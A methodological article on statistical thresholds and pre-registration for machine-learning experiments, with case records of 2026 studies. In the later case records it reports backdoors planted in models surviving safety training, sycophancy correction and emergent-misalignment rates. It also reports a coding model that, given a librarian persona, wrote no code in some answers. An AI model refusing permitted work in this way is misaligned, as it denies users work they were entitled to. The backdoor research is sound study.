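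*ε-SegFormer* (2026), a paper on labelling electron-microscope images, sets its threshold at one standard error of the difference. This threshold shrinks with more runs, but two identical configurations would still differ by more than that about a third of the time. The paper also gives the values at two standard errors, and an analysis of variance in its appendix finds no significant difference among its eight configurations on any of four measures.

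Using other arms to help estimate the spread can lower the threshold considerably. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) compares 16 configurations of a small language model, one trained five times and the others twice. Two runs of a single configuration give one degree of freedom for estimating the spread, while pooling all the configurations gives 19. This lowers the two-sided critical value of t from 12.7 to 2.1.

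Pooling assumes the configurations have the same spread, which may be false. Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, fine-tuned a model that chooses among named options. The standard deviation was 1.6 points across two seeds with a fifth of the training data, but 0.1 across four seeds with all of it. A team that took its spread from the full-data runs would accept almost any difference between runs on a fifth of the data.

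Khan and Misri also describe the 2.2-point gain from using three-quarters of the data instead of half as larger than two standard deviations. The standard deviation of 0.7 points came from two runs. With two baseline runs and one treated run, the corrected threshold is 5.4 points.

### When treated runs have their own seed spread

These thresholds assume that treated runs vary as much as baseline runs. A treatment may leave the average score unchanged but make training less stable. If it doubles the spread across seeds, a single treated run will pass the 5 per cent threshold for five baseline runs about 16 per cent of the time. The team cannot detect this problem from one treated run, but with three or more it can estimate both spreads and use Welch's test.

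A frozen control can lead to the same error, because its spread doesn't include variation between training seeds. That spread is suitable for testing whether one trained model differs from the original, but too small for testing whether the training recipe works in general.

Some treated results have no seed spread. If a researcher computes a steering direction from a fixed set of examples and tests it without random sampling, repeating the procedure gives the same result. The relevant variation is then the spread among random directions, and only drawing more of them can improve the test.

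When runs are paired by seed, the threshold depends on the spread of the differences between paired runs instead of the spread within each arm. If each arm has variance σ² and paired runs have correlation ρ, the differences have variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). For a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level, pairing narrows the interval only if ρ exceeds about 0.6 with three pairs, 0.3 with five, or 0.14 with ten.

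Pairing arms by seed helps most when the seed affects both arms in the same way. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), a study of errors in the memory that an AI agent writes for itself, the seed determines the topic and the false value that the researchers insert. Runs with the same seed were so similar that 45 runs on nine seeds carried about as much information as 12 independent ones. Treating all 45 as independent gave a standard error of 0.056 for the average, when the correct value was 0.105. Comparing arms within each seed cancels the part of the seed's effect that the arms share.

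The benefit of sharing a seed is less clear when the seed sets only initial weights and data order. Chang and colleagues found that sharing either of these at pretraining did not detectably make refusals more alike. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* notes that its configurations may have correlated errors because they share data streams, but two seeds are too few to estimate the correlation. A team with so few seeds should choose between paired and unpaired tests in advance.

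### The rank rule

All of these thresholds rely on scores being normally distributed. *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, which applies the Crawford–Howell test to a neurological patient, warns that strongly skewed scores produce too many false positives with 20 or fewer controls. Few safety experiments have more than 20 baseline runs, which serve as the controls.

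A team can avoid the assumption by using only the order of the results. Suppose it has one treated result and B random draws. If the treated result is no different from a random draw, each of the B + 1 results is equally likely to be the highest. The probability that the treated one comes first is therefore 1/(B + 1). If b of the random draws are at least as high as the treated result,

p = (b + 1) / (B + 1)

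With five random draws, the smallest possible p-value is 1/6, or about 0.17, even if the treated result is far above all of them. It takes 19 draws to reach 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. With 19 draws, the treated result fails at the 5 per cent level if even one draw beats it. With 39 draws it can still pass if one draw beats it, and with 99 it can still pass if four do.

Researchers sometimes calculate b/B instead, which gives a p-value of zero when no draw beats the treated result. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2016) shows that this understates the p-value by about 1/B and often raises the false-positive rate. The extra 1 counts the observed result as one of the possible arrangements. When the draws are distinct random relabellings of the same data, the formula gives an exact p-value under conditions given in *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014).

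The Pythia 1B result in *Spectral Probe-Circuits* shows how the two rules differ. Disabling the chosen attention heads reduced accuracy to zero, below all nine random draws, so the rank rule gives p = 0.10. A two-standard-deviation rule based on the eight later draws would require a negative accuracy, so no result could pass it. With ten more random draws, the rank rule could have given a significant result.

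Correcting for several comparisons increases the number of random draws needed. Luo and colleagues began their steering audit with 100 random directions per family. After correction for three comparisons, the smallest possible p-value was 3/101, or about 0.03, so no direction could have passed their 1 per cent threshold. They calculated that they needed at least 299 draws per family and chose 320, which gives a direction that beats every draw a corrected p-value of 0.0093.

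Computing time usually limits the number of draws. In *How large an effect would we have seen?* (2026), a study of decoding speech from brain recordings, the researchers shuffled the labels 200 times and repeated the whole analysis each time. They used 50 shuffles when each repetition required retraining a neural network, which can still give a p-value as low as 0.02. They shuffled labels only within each participant, because mixing participants would also have destroyed differences between people that were unrelated to the labels. The rank rule doesn't require normally distributed results, but it needs random draws that differ from the treated result only in the thing being tested.

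If the team can repeat the treatment with new seeds, it should divide its runs more evenly between treatment and baseline. With one treated run, reaching a one-sided p-value of 0.05 takes 19 baseline runs, or 20 runs in total. With two treated runs, five baseline runs can be enough, for a total of seven. There are 21 ways to choose which two of the seven carry the treated label, so if both treated runs beat all five baseline runs, the one-sided p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

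### The best of ten attempts

A researcher who tries ten prompts and reports the best one should compare its score with the best of ten random attempts rather than the average of one, because each prompt is another chance to score well by luck. Yauney and Mimno (2024) derive this baseline for multiple-choice tests in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*.

Suppose a guesser answers n questions and has a probability q of getting each one right. The number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. Let F(k) be the probability that one guesser gets k or fewer right. If t guessers answer independently, the probability that all of them get k or fewer is F(k)ᵗ. The probability that the best score is exactly k is therefore

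P(best = k) = F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ

The expected accuracy of the best guesser is the average of k/n over this distribution:

expected best accuracy = (1/n) × Σ k × [F(k)ᵗ − F(k − 1)ᵗ], summed over k from 0 to n

A random guesser answering 100 yes-or-no questions scores 50 per cent on average. The probability that one guesser gets 57 or fewer right is 0.933, so the probability that ten guessers all do is 0.933¹⁰, or about 0.50. The best of ten therefore has about an even chance of scoring 58 or more, and its expected score is about 58 per cent. With 1,000 questions, individual scores would be much closer to 50 per cent, and even the best of 10,000 guessers would be expected to score below 57.5 per cent.

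The expected maximum should not be the acceptance threshold, because about half of all searches with no real effect would pass it. The threshold can instead be based on the probability that the best of t guessers scores at least k, which Yauney and Mimno give as 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ, where F is the cumulative distribution function of one guesser's score. A score of 60 out of 100 has a p-value of 0.03 for a single attempt, but 0.25 for the best of ten. To pass at the 5 per cent level, a single attempt needs 59 correct answers and the best of ten needs 64.

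"Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning" reports 288 searches for the best prompt, using 16 tasks and six compressed language models with about 7 billion parameters each. Each search tried up to 200 sets of worked examples in the prompt and kept the best. In 255 searches, the best result beat the usual baseline, which is the average score from random guessing. But 56 of those 255 did not beat the best score expected from as many random guessers as there were sets tried. This correction matters less when models score well above chance. It changed only five of 152 apparent successes in another team's published results, which came from trying ten wordings of each instruction on a harder set of tasks.

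Yauney and Mimno also tested how well the stronger baseline predicts whether a chosen prompt will beat chance on new questions. Its predictions were correct 79 per cent of the time, compared with 82 per cent for the usual baseline. But the chosen prompts beat chance on new questions 73 per cent of the time, so a baseline that nearly always predicts success will score well on this measure. The stronger baseline produced fewer false positives, which matters more for an acceptance rule.

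The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but ten prompts given to the same model usually aren't. If their scores rise and fall together, the search has fewer than ten independent chances to get a high score by luck, so the baseline is too strict. The baseline can also be too lenient when one answer is more common than the other. If 65 per cent of the correct answers on a test are "yes", a prompt that makes the model always answer "yes" scores 65 per cent even if the model ignores the questions.

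When a team searches over layers, checkpoints or steering strengths, it can run the same search on the random baseline. If it tests a direction at 20 layers and reports the best result, it should also test every random direction at those 20 layers and keep the best result for each. The rank rule then applies to these best results without any assumption about how the layers are related. This multiplies the number of evaluations by 20, so choosing the layer on separate data and registering it often takes less compute.

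Only the researchers know how many attempts to allow for. Yauney and Mimno looked at a random sample of 20 papers on in-context learning from a 2023 conference. Three stated that they reported the best of several prompts, and only one of those three reported how many times the researchers had used the validation set.

### Comparing two single scores

Sometimes researchers have one score for each of two models and an estimate of the noise from elsewhere. Chanin (2026) derives a threshold for this case in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks a language model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers compare designs on a set of benchmarks called SAEBench, often evaluating each design once.

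Chanin evaluated the same autoencoder five times with new evaluation seeds. If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, the difference between two single scores has an estimated standard deviation of √2 × s. Five scores leave four degrees of freedom, so the difference must exceed 2.78 × √2 × s, or 3.93s, to be significant at the two-sided 5 per cent level. If the true standard deviation were known, the threshold would be 2.77 times that value.

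One of the most stable measures tests how well a few features identify a concept. On this measure, where a perfect score is 1, two autoencoders must differ by at least 0.008 for the difference to be accepted. Another measure tests how well disabling selected features affects one concept but not others. Its threshold was 0.083, nearly as large as the average score of 0.094, so a single evaluation has almost no chance of showing which of two similar autoencoders is better.

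With S evaluations of each autoencoder, the threshold becomes t × s × √(2/S), with 2S − 2 degrees of freedom. Chanin gives approximate values of 1.6s for three evaluations and 1.0s for five, but the formula gives 2.3s and 1.5s. Using the smaller values would raise the false-positive rate from 5 per cent to about 12 per cent with three evaluations and 15 per cent with five.

The thresholds also don't transfer well between models. Chanin says the spread differs between autoencoders by up to about a factor of two, but in his detailed results for one of the harder measures, it ranges from 0.007 for a Llama autoencoder to 0.060 for a GPT-2 autoencoder. The threshold for the GPT-2 autoencoder would be 0.24, which is higher than its average score of 0.22.

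All these figures measure noise in evaluating a finished autoencoder. They can support the claim that one autoencoder scores better than another, but not the claim that one training method is better. Chanin also trained four variants of a design with three seeds each. On several measures, a different variant scored best with each seed.

### When the baseline varies more than the null

Calculating a random baseline sometimes involves random steps. In *Excess Separability*, Braun (2026) tests for benchmark contamination, the presence of test questions in a model's training data. He trains probes at each layer to distinguish suspect questions from reference questions the model has not seen, then measures how probe accuracy changes with depth.

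A probe can also succeed because the two sets differ in wording. To account for this, Braun splits the reference questions into two groups that differ in wording about as much as the original sets do, and repeats the measurement on them. The model saw neither group in training, so the second measurement gives a baseline for the effect of wording alone. He subtracts this baseline from the original result and compares the remainder with a null distribution from shuffled labels.

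In the first version of the test, every shuffle used the same baseline. But that baseline came from one random split, and another split would have given a different value. Braun checked this on a model with 1.4 billion parameters, whose developers had added benchmark questions to its training data either 7 or 50 times. In each of four tests, he repeated the split with eight seeds. The standard deviation of the baseline was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the null distribution.

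His remedy is to add a random error to each value in the null distribution, drawn from a normal distribution with the baseline's standard deviation. Variances add, so the new null is wider by a factor of

√(1 + r²)

where r is the ratio of the two standard deviations. For the only significant result, r was 1.31, which makes the null 1.65 times as wide. The p-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745. There were already reasons to doubt that result, because it came from the model that had seen the questions seven times, and neither test on the model that had seen them 50 times was significant.

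The term r² has the same role as 1/m in the corrected threshold. Subtracting the mean of five baseline runs adds a fifth to the variance, and subtracting a single run doubles it. Braun's baseline added 1.7 times the original variance, so it was a noisier reference than a single baseline run in an ordinary experiment.

The corrected p-value is approximate. Braun acknowledges that the baseline and the main result share some reference questions, so their errors may not be independent, and that eight splits give a noisy estimate of the spread. If the errors are normal, the 95 per cent interval for that spread runs from about two-thirds of the estimate to twice it, so the p-value could be anywhere from roughly 0.03 to 0.20. He recommends treating results near the boundary as unresolved, which corresponds to "inconclusive" in a three-way acceptance rule. Averaging the baseline over many splits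 would reduce the problem, but not in proportion to their number, because the splits reuse the same questions.

### Which rule to register

| Rule for accepting a result | Assumptions | Suitable situation |
|---|---|---|
| More than two standard deviations above the baseline mean | Normal scores, with the true mean and spread nearly known | A baseline with at least nine runs, or about 20 if the error rate should be close to 2.3% |
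| Above baseline mean + t × s × √(1 + 1/m) | Normal scores and equal spreads | One treated run against a few baseline runs |
| Mean of n treated runs above baseline mean + t × s × √(1/n + 1/m) | Normal scores and equal spreads | Several treated runs of a recipe that is unlikely to change the spread |
| Welch's test | Normal scores, but spreads may differ | At least three runs in each arm |
| Test on differences between runs with the same seed | Normal differences and a high enough correlation within pairs | Five or more pairs in which the seed fixes the data or the test |
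| Rank rule: (b + 1)/(B + 1) at or below the threshold | The treated result is interchangeable with the random draws if there is no effect | Skewed scores and at least 19 cheap random draws |
| Best-of-t rule: 1 − F(k − 1)ᵗ at or below the threshold | Independent guesses with a known chance of success | The best of several prompts on a multiple-choice test |
| Rank rule with the same search applied to every random draw | As for the rank rule | The best of several layers, checkpoints or strengths |
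| Two single scores differ by more than t × s × √2 | Normal scores and a spread measured on the same benchmark and a similar model | Two finished models with one evaluation each |
| Null distribution widened by √(1 + r²) | Roughly normal baseline error, independent of the null | A baseline that depends on a random split or search |

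## Case records: what pre-registered studies fixed and what happened

Researchers who register an acceptance rule still have to apply it when a run fails, an effect is too small to measure or one result looks wrong. Five studies from 2026 record how researchers handled such cases. Two relate to AI safety. Canale measured how the effort of correcting a model's faults grows with the model's size. Angdembay (2026), in *How Reliable Are Explanations of Language Models That Detect Insider Threats?*, tested explanations of models that flag employees who may be misusing their access.

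The other three studies supply only a method. *TypedCSIP* trains a classifier to find conflicts between laws. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (Fischetti, 2026) examines whether a model can usefully train on the same batch several times in a row. *The Librarian Who Refused to Code* (Salomon, Israel and colleagues, 2026) gives coding models fictional biographies and measures what changes.

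| Study | Relevance | How the researchers settled the number of runs | Where they recorded the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| *TypedCSIP* | Method only | 18 seeds per arm, with no additions allowed | Open Science Framework |
| Fischetti | Method only | A registered stopping rule, ending at 8 seeds per setting | Open Science Framework |
| Salomon and colleagues | Method only | Variance measured beforehand, giving 5 answers per cell | Signed commit in a repository |
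| Canale | Safety | 3 seeds per model size, but 1 at the largest size | Open Science Framework |
| Angdembay | Security and interpretability | 3 new training seeds, with at least 10 usable cases per test | Commits made before each run |

All these records are self-reported. The teams have one to four members, and their papers are mostly preprints, so peer reviewers may not have checked the accounts.

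### Eighteen seeds and no more

*TypedCSIP* fixed 18 seeds per arm and ruled out adding more. It computed the seeds from the hash of an earlier registration, so nobody could pick favourable ones. Backup seeds named in advance could replace only runs whose training had failed.

The acceptance rule required an average gain over the baseline of at least 0.8 points. It also required two 95 per cent confidence intervals for the gain, one from a bootstrap over seeds and one from a t-test, to lie above zero. The gain was 0.916 points with the main language model and 1.288 with a second one, and both results passed.

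With 18 matched pairs, a t-test has 80 per cent power to detect a gain of about 0.7 standard deviations of the paired differences. If the true gain were exactly 0.8 points, the observed average would miss the 0.8-point requirement half the time, however many seeds the team ran. A team therefore can't require the observed average to reach its smallest effect of interest and still have 80 per cent power for that effect.

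The fixed plan also made an awkward result harder to omit. The team had a descriptive label for gains of at least one point. The registered version of the method fell short of that threshold on the main model, while an older, simpler version gained 1.137 points on the same seeds. The team concludes that the component it had added to the new version was not needed for the gain. Without a registration, it could have presented the simpler version as its main result and left out the comparison.

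All the runs classified the same 696 records, of which 452 shared a higher law and an expert's correction with a training record. The gain was still positive on the other 244 records, with both intervals above zero. The registration covers only what the paper calls its v6 measurements, so earlier rounds of work on the benchmark could have shaped the method.

### A stopping rule and an arm with a known answer

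Fischetti trained a language model with 49 million parameters using batches of 32, 128 or 512 examples. The model took one training step on each batch in the baseline arm and four in the reuse arm. He measured how many steps each arm needed to reach a fixed loss, and called the extra steps in the reuse arm the penalty. He hypothesized that the penalty shrinks as batches grow.

He registered three possible verdicts:

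- The hypothesis is supported if the penalty falls significantly between the smallest and largest batches and the estimate falls by at least half.
- It is refuted if the confidence interval excludes a fall of half or more.
- Any other result is inconclusive, and he makes no claim in either direction.

The planned test compares the logarithms of the penalties, which don't exist if a penalty is zero or negative. Under the pre-registered rule, if any seed gives such a penalty, the test uses plain differences for every seed. This rule was probably needed. With large batches, the reuse arm reached the target on 0.221 times as much fresh data as the baseline. Since it used each batch for four steps, it took 0.88 times as many steps as the baseline, a penalty of about −12 per cent. Without the rule, handling such a penalty would have meant dropping seeds or changing the test after seeing the results.

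A third arm drew four fresh batches at a time, shuffled their examples and used each example once. This procedure is equivalent to the baseline, so the true ratio between the two arms is 1, and any measured departure from 1 is noise. Fischetti had intended the arm to test something else, but a review of his code showed that it couldn't. He decided to use it to measure noise before any of the confirmatory runs took place.

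The ratio's standard deviation across seeds was about 3 per cent with the smallest batches and 6 per cent with the largest. With the larger spread, the average ratio over eight seeds has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5 per cent. Unlike a frozen control, this arm includes the randomness of training. It also takes as much compute as a treated arm, which is probably why few teams run one.

The apparent 12 per cent saving exceeds that margin, but the learning-rate schedule could also explain it. The learning rate falls during training, and the reuse arm, with four times as many steps planned, was earlier in its schedule when it reached the target. Fischetti had registered a control that puts the arms on the same schedule, but with eight seeds it could not separate the two explanations. He therefore claims only that reuse saves data when batches are large. With batches of 32, the reuse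 arm used more fresh data than the baseline, and so took more than four times as many steps.

### Gates built after three failures

Salomon and colleagues describe three failures in earlier rounds of their own project. In the first, they signed the registration on the day they collected the data, used measures too weak to detect the subtle behaviours they were looking for, and explained away the null result afterwards. In the second, they ran the experiment on six models instead of two while the registration was unsigned and full of placeholders. In the third, a program for testing the analysis software generated synthetic measurements that matched the expected result, and the analysis script would have processed them as real data.

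They then set up five checks, or gates, each of which can block the experiment:

- **Gate 0** reads the list of models from a locked file and aborts if the number is wrong. A request to add a model counts as a proposed amendment, which needs a new signature.
- **Gate 1** requires a complete registration, signed through an outside channel at least 24 hours before the run.
- **Gate 2** stops the study if the tasks are too easy or too hard.
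- **Gate 3** sets the number of runs per cell from the variance measured within cells.
- **Gate 4** locks the sampling settings and bars anyone from reading the answers during collection.

The experiment combined four system prompts, 12 programming tasks and two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with five answers per combination, or 480 in all. One prompt had no biography, and the others described a thorough engineer, a minimalist engineer and a research librarian. According to the log, the agent running the experiment did not call the models until the document was signed, and it stopped when a setting did not match that document.

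The gates caught the kinds of fault that had prompted them but did not prevent other problems. At Gate 2, both models solved nearly every task. The team signed an amendment removing correctness from the main outcomes instead of finding harder tasks. The study could then no longer show that a biography improves code, because the models had almost no room to improve.

Gate 3 measured the wrong variance for the study's main claim. It measured how much answers to the same prompt varied, which helps to decide how many answers to collect but not how many tasks to include. The registered analysis assumed that a biography has the same effect on every task. It found strong evidence that the two models reacted differently (p = 0.00003 for output length). When the team later allowed for differences between the 12 tasks, p rose to 0.0074, just below the registered threshold of 0.0083. One task's prompt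 accidentally revealed part of its hidden tests, and without that task p was 0.0185. For correctness, the same reanalysis raised p from 0.00000004 to 0.12.

The p-value for output length also depended on how failed answers were treated. Six GPT-5.5 answers hit the length limit and came back empty. The registered test gave p = 0.008 with them included, again barely below the threshold, and the much smaller value with them left out. Salomon and colleagues report both. The length limit was one of the locked settings, so they could have registered a rule for answers that reached it.

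The team had not planned to measure its most striking result. Given the librarian's biography, which doesn't mention code, Claude Opus included a disclaimer in 55 of 60 answers and wrote no code in 12. Its average correctness fell from 0.92 to 0.67. GPT-5.5 never added a disclaimer or left out the code. The team defined these counts after reading the answers, so it labels them exploratory and proposes to register them for a new study. Outsiders can't verify the signature from the released files alone, so they have to take the team's word for when the whole registration was made.

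### One run at 72 billion parameters

Canale asked whether larger models need more correction in proportion to their size. He used seven versions of the open model Qwen2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and trained a small add-on for each to correct a particular fault. He measured how many training examples it took to bring the fault below a target rate and keep it there at the next checkpoint. The model's score on a general knowledge test also had to stay within two points of its starting value.

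For sycophancy, each test question began with a person stating an opinion. The untrained models agreed with that opinion 61 per cent of the time at the smallest size and 96 per cent at the largest. Training taught each model to give the same answer it had given when no opinion was stated. The target was 55 per cent agreement, against a reference level of 50 per cent.

Canale converted the number of examples into computing effort and fitted a growth exponent, where 1 means that effort grows in proportion to model size. His registered rule used an interval for the exponent, corrected for five analyses. The verdict was "scaling helps" if the whole interval lay below 0.9, correction "keeps pace" with size if it lay between 0.9 and 1.1, and "alignment debt" if it lay above 1.1. An interval that crossed a boundary left the risk undetermined.

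The registration specified three seeds at every size except the largest, which had one. That single run hovered around the sycophancy target and met it only at the last checkpoint. Between the two largest sizes, the exponent jumped to 4.1. At that rate, the 72-billion-parameter model would need about 12 times as many examples as the 32-billion-parameter model. The jump fit Canale's theory that the exponent rises with size if several faults with different growth rates are mixed together. He noted that he couldn't tell such a rise from noise with one seed, and trained two more models at 72 billion parameters instead of presenting the result as support.

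Both met the target after 128 to 256 examples, as did the models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. He kept the registered estimate as the main result and reported the new one beside it as a deviation.

| Sycophancy result | One seed at 72 billion (registered) | Three seeds at 72 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Growth exponent, all sizes | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Interval used for the verdict | 0.52 to 1.27 | 0.52 to 1.15 |
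| Growth exponent from 7 billion upwards | 1.22 | 0.93 |
| p-value for a changing exponent | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Verdict | Undetermined | Undetermined |

Keeping the registered estimate first protected the verdict from a choice Canale made after seeing the results. He added seeds to check a run that looked unusually slow, but he might not have noticed one that was unusually fast. Checking only slow runs at the largest size pushes the exponent down, because new seeds dilute the unlucky slow runs while lucky fast runs stay as they are. Here the verdict is the same with or without the extra seeds. If they had moved the interval below 0.9, a reader would have needed the registered verdict to see that "scaling helps" depended on an unplanned addition.

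The new runs are still good evidence on the narrower question of whether the jump was real. The fit to the smaller models predicted a range for 72 billion parameters before those runs were done, and both results fell within it.

One of three runs at this size was slow, so the 95 per cent interval for the true share of slow runs is 1 to 91 per cent. Three runs are too few to show that slow runs are rare, or for a developer correcting a single large model to judge whether it might need more than ten times the usual amount of training.

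Because Canale first trained only one seed at 72 billion parameters, the curve had a misleading jump at its most important end, and he had to do two more runs anyway. The other two faults he fitted in this way, false answers and risky stated goals such as seeking power, still have only one run each at 72 billion. Their exponents also seem to rise towards 1 at the top of the range, and a similar chance result could have contributed to that. He could have pre-registered a rule to train two more seeds at the largest size for every fault if the single run there fell outside the range predicted from the other sizes.

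Settling the sycophancy question would take roughly 20 times as many runs, because with an estimate of 0.83, the interval would have to shrink to less than a quarter of its width to fall below 0.9. The test is also weak because its 2,000 items come from only 55 questions. When Canale accounted for the choice of questions, the registered interval widened to 0.30–1.49.

### Runs that never reach the target

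In a fourth part of his study, Canale planted a backdoor in each of five models and then gave them safety training. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. When half of the training prompts contained the trigger, 128 to 256 examples removed the backdoor at every model size, but when none did, it survived 4,096 examples in four of the five models.

Runs that never reach the target have no example count to fit, so the registered method counts them as needing more examples than the largest number tested. Dropping them would leave only the successes and make the backdoor look easy to remove. So many runs missed the target that the method could not estimate an exponent. The rule also required the same verdict in both training conditions, so the backdoor result is undetermined.

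Canale had also registered a minimum of five model sizes per fit, after screening out models too weak for the task. He used the same plan to replicate the study on another model family, Qwen3, with a new statement fixed in advance. Only three sizes passed the screen for sycophancy, so he did not run that part. The two faults he tested got the same verdict as before, "scaling helps", with exponents of −0.53 for false answers and 0.30 for risky goals.

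The second of those verdicts is fragile because it depends on the smallest Qwen3 model, which lost too much general knowledge under the correction to ever meet the target. Canale had also registered a variation without the limit on lost knowledge, and there the exponent is 0.59 and the verdict is undetermined. A registered variation like this is more informative than the bare replication because it shows which decision the verdict depends on.

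### Ten usable cases or no verdict

Angdembay studied language models trained on simulated logs of office workers' activity. A model used as a detector flags days whose records it predicts poorly. Researchers explain a flag by identifying features, which are patterns of activity inside the model that are stronger on days of misuse. They test the explanation by removing the features and comparing the effect with that of a control edit, which is as similar as possible but leaves the features in place.

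"As similar as possible" requires a way to measure similarity, and the choice of measure affects the result. Angdembay calculates how far the measure would have to change before the difference between removal and control disappears, and calls this distance the tipping radius. A small radius means an auditor could erase the finding with a small change to the measure.

He claimed that the radius is usually small on days when the features have a measurable effect. Under each of two standard measures of similarity, the registered test required a median radius of at most 0.5 and at least ten days with an effect above a set size. With fewer than ten such days, the test would count as uninformative. He had formed the claim after a first sample contradicted his original prediction, so he tested it on a second sample of workers, where it held.

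That result still came from one trained detector. He then retrained it with three new seeds and tested each on the same 600 days.

| New training seed | Days on which a control could be built and the removal had an effect | Days above the set effect size, under the two measures | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 67 | 4 and 3 | Uninformative |
| 44 | 73 | 13 and 11 | Replicated |
| 45 | 64 | 8 and 9 | Uninformative |

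One of the three seeds replicated the result. Seed 45 failed only because it missed the minimum of ten; it met every other requirement, with median radii of 0.09 and 0.08. With a minimum of eight, two of the three seeds would have replicated the result. There is no statistical reason to prefer ten to eight here, so researchers have to choose the minimum before collecting the data.

Angdembay describes the failures as a lack of measurable cases, not as evidence against the claim. That is fair, since no informative test of the retrained detectors contradicted the claim. But the original detector had 196 usable days, nearly three times as many as any of the new ones. It seems to have been unusual, and a plan based on it overestimated how many cases later detectors would provide. A pilot with two or three seeds would probably have shown this.

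Results were similarly mixed for detectors built on other models or data. One based on Llama had three usable days out of 600, one based on Gemma had at most two days above the required effect size, and a detector trained on real login records had one. Two detectors trained on activity logs from a competition passed. Their training logs covered only 12 people, and a second registered test needed 25, so the researcher had dropped that requirement for them before running anything. Of the eight further detectors, including the three new seeds, three supported the claim and five could not be used to test it.

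The "unscoreable" category in *Natural Ungrokking*, whose ledger of predictions lists failures as well as successes, serves the same purpose.

### A rule that no result could pass

Angdembay also ran the test on public language models reading ordinary web text. For Pythia, the registered plan included a check that a simple approximation predicted the model's behaviour. One of six cases failed the check, the run stopped, and the verdict was "does not replicate". Rounding error caused the failure. He had copied a low-precision setting from a larger model that needed it to fit in memory. A second run at higher precision replicated the result. He reports both runs and still counts the failure, which gives 13 successes in 14 main runs on public models.

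Angdembay handled this the same way as Canale, but the case for believing the later result is stronger. Rounding error is a fault in the instrument, and Angdembay could demonstrate it without checking whether the claim held. But a slow training run is one of the outcomes the experiment was supposed to measure.

In another case, the registered rule could not be met. Angdembay applied the test to a small network of an older kind, whose relevant layer had 64 units. The rule, carried over from the language models, required a certain ratio to be at least 5. The ratio can't exceed the square root of the number of units, then divided by 2.72, which is 2.9 for 64 units. A layer needs about 185 units to reach 5. He noticed this only after the result was in, and left the verdict as "does not replicate". Without this requirement, one of the two runs would have passed.

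A team can find such errors before registering by inventing data in which its claim is true and running the planned analysis on them. If the rule rejects those data, the rule is flawed. The team must keep the invented data separate from the real results, as the third failure of Salomon and colleagues shows.

Researchers can also use a pilot to correct a rule. For another public model, DeepSeek, Angdembay twice changed how he selected features after trying his method on 60 pilot documents. The original method picked a feature that was active almost everywhere, and its replacement picked features with no overall effect. He recorded both changes before running the main test on 1,000 separate documents.

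### Forty-eight questions or eight

Pre-registration can fix the test questions as well as the seeds. Betley and colleagues, who first reported emergent misalignment, tested their fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight selected questions and 48 pre-registered ones. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, 20 per cent of the answers to the selected questions were misaligned, compared with 6 per cent of the answers to the pre-registered ones.

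Both figures describe the same kind of model, so the difference comes from the questions. The eight questions were selected to display the behaviour, so they show that it exists and what it looks like, but they overstate how often it occurs, just as the best three of six seeds overstate a treatment's effect. The 48 questions give a better estimate of the rate, but only for questions like those the researchers wrote, which are not a random sample of what users ask.

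The choice of questions also affects how many answers a follow-up needs. If 20 per cent of answers are misaligned, 14 independent answers give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At 6 per cent, it takes 49. A team that chose its sample size based on the eight selected questions and then used a broader set could easily see no misaligned answers and conclude that the effect had failed to replicate.

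## Evidence and arguments on whether pre-registration works

The case records show that researchers can stick to a registered rule even when the result is unwelcome. They don't show that registration made the findings more reliable, because nobody ran the same studies without it. The best comparative evidence comes from medicine and psychology, and it has serious gaps.

### Heart trials before and after 2000

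Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, collected 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

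Registration could produce such a fall by making researchers name their main outcome in advance. Seven of the 30 earlier papers did not clearly identify one, so the researchers could have chosen whichever measure came out best. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If they had been free to call that measure the main outcome, about half of the later trials would have counted as successes, close to the share before 2000.

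But anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the difference between the two groups, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. They found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons are an unlikely cause. They could not rule out better routine care, which leaves a new treatment less to improve, or the institute's closer involvement in the trials.

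A further doubt is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their researchers could have registered there only after the work had begun. The outcomes also changed. Ten of the 17 early successes were on intermediate measures such as blood pressure, weight or the width of an artery, and only four of the later trials used such a measure as their main outcome. This change doesn't explain the whole fall in successes, because among trials that counted deaths or disease events, 7 of 14 early ones found a benefit, compared with 1 of 21 later ones.

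### Registered reports and ordinary papers in psychology

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96 per cent of the ordinary papers and 44 per cent of the registered reports.

Registration alone may not explain the gap, because registered reports also come with peer review of the plan and a promise to publish. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, researchers can make only minor changes to an accepted plan, and only with the editor's approval. Researchers may also use registered reports for different questions than they study in other papers, since those who expect a null result gain most from a guarantee of publication.

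Publication bias alone can create a large gap. *Implementing open science and reproducible research practices in mental health research* cites a finding that 98 per cent of positive antidepressant trials are published, compared with 48 per cent of negative ones. If psychology journals filtered results in the same way, a true success rate of 44 per cent would look like 62 per cent. For it to look like 96 per cent, they would need to publish only about 3 per cent of negative results. Unless journals filter that heavily, part of the gap must come from flexible analysis, which registration restricts, or from differences in the hypotheses, which are unrelated to registration.

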